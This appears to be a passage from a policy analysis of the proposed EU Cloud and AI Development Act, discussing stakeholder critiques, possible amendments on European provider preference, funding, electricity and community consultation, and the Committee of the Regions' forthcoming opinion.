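Open Future published its critique on 3 November. Besides loopholes in the assurance levels, it argues that the proposal presents reliance on foreign providers as a matter of sovereignty but treats it as an information security problem, so somebody has to identify a risk before restrictions apply. Open Future wants public purchasing to help build a European supply of open-source, interoperable technology. An amendment with that aim would let a city favour such a supplier even for its parks department, where a foreign shutdown would do little harm.

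CCIA Europe (2026) called on Parliament and the Council to abandon the proposal and work on a single framework for using cloud and AI at scale. Parliament can reject a proposal at first reading, but that looks unlikely after its resolution. CCIA Europe has a better chance of weakening individual articles, especially in the Council, where governments have disagreed for years about ownership rules in a planned EU certification scheme for cloud services.

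### The request to favour European providers

No confirmed amendment gives the "Union added value" criterion a significant weight or makes the 25% objective for small companies a shared requirement. An amendment to the criterion's weight would have to replace the words in Article 32 that keep it "ancillary and not decisive", ideally with a minimum percentage.

The exact weight given to added value would matter in the final negotiations. In the earlier invented contest, the American bid leads by 90 to 80 on price and quality but scores nothing for added value, and the European bid overtakes it at a weight of about 9%. The American bid wins by 82.8 points to 81.6 at 8%, and the European bid wins by 82 to 81 at 10%. If Parliament asked for a minimum of 15% and the Council wanted none, a halfway compromise of 7.5% would look like a success for Parliament, but the American company would still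 win this contract.

The S&D group's demand is related but stricter, because an "essential" criterion could exclude a foreign company altogether, while a weight lets it win with a good enough bid. Amazon's European cloud business could easily show that it has a registered office in the EU, since it already has a company registered in Luxembourg. The ownership requirement would exclude it, and is also the part of the demand most likely to cause a trade dispute.

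### The request for secure funding

No confirmed amendment secures money for cloud and AI, and a protected amount would have to come from the separate budget negotiations. Parliament and the Council could change Article 6(3) so that EU programmes "shall" support the research initiatives instead of "may", but unless an amount is set, the EU could meet that duty with very little money.

One sentence in Article 7 of CADA could require the Commission to publish the overview of available financing six months before governments have to finish their national strategies. This would cost almost nothing and take no money from other programmes, so it is probably the Committee's easiest request to grant.

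Others have also asked for funding, but not for quite the same purpose. Connect Europe wants sustained investment support that companies can actually get. The S&D roadmap called for long-term funding to design and manufacture semiconductors, so data centres might receive none of it even if Parliament granted the request in full.

### The requests on electricity

The Committee's two requests on electricity need different kinds of amendment, and neither has a confirmed match.

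The duty on network operators to state their available capacity within six months could go into the articles on acceleration zones, but it would then help only developers inside a zone. A rule for all applicants would fit better in EU electricity law, so a member who supports the idea might pursue it through the European Grids Package instead of amending CADA.

Assessing Europe's power generation could be a new task for the Commission under Article 15. But if the law enters into force in 2029, the first results would come after governments had started choosing zones. The Commission would do better to make the assessment during the negotiations, when Parliament and the Council could still change the target or its conditions.

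On 2 December, Beyond Fossil Fuels called for a pause and an impact assessment. The call came too late to influence the rapporteurs' draft, but other members could still use it for their own amendments.

### The requests on communities

There is no confirmed amendment on consulting trade unions, consumer groups and civil society about the national strategies. Such an amendment would be simple to write, since Article 7 would need only a list of organisations to consult and a requirement to publish their responses.

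The other request, that designating a zone depend on a social and environmental assessment, also has no confirmed match and is harder to meet. Parliament and the Council would have to decide what result should stop a government from going ahead. They would probably also have to extend the six-month deadline for the first zones, because studying water, health and employment across a large site takes time. National governments would have to do this work, which gives them a reason to resist the requirement in the Council. A likely compromise would require the assessment but leave the decision to the government, so residents would be better informed about the zone without gaining any more power to prevent it.

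### The Committee of the Regions

The European Committee of the Regions, a second advisory body, is preparing its own opinion. Its members are local and regional politicians, such as mayors and councillors, and many of them deal with planning applications for data centres. The two treaty articles on which CADA is based require Parliament and the Council to consult only the EESC, but the Committee of the Regions may give an opinion when it believes regional interests are involved.

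René Jansen, a Dutch member from the European Alliance group, is in charge of the European Committee of the Regions' opinion. The Committee's *Stakeholder consultation on Cloud and AI Development Act* announces a meeting in Brussels where he gathers views for it. The opinion is therefore still being drafted and has no confirmed adoption date. One of the Committee's six specialist commissions normally votes on a draft before the full assembly adopts it.

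The opinion will come too late for the rapporteurs' draft, though members of Parliament could still use it in the negotiations. It could add to the EESC's requests on communities, which focus on organised groups and assessments. A mayor is more likely to ask whether the town council can refuse a data centre after the national government has issued a permit for the whole zone. The opinion won't necessarily support the EESC's, because local politicians also have reasons to want the zones, such as a former industrial town's possible need for investment.
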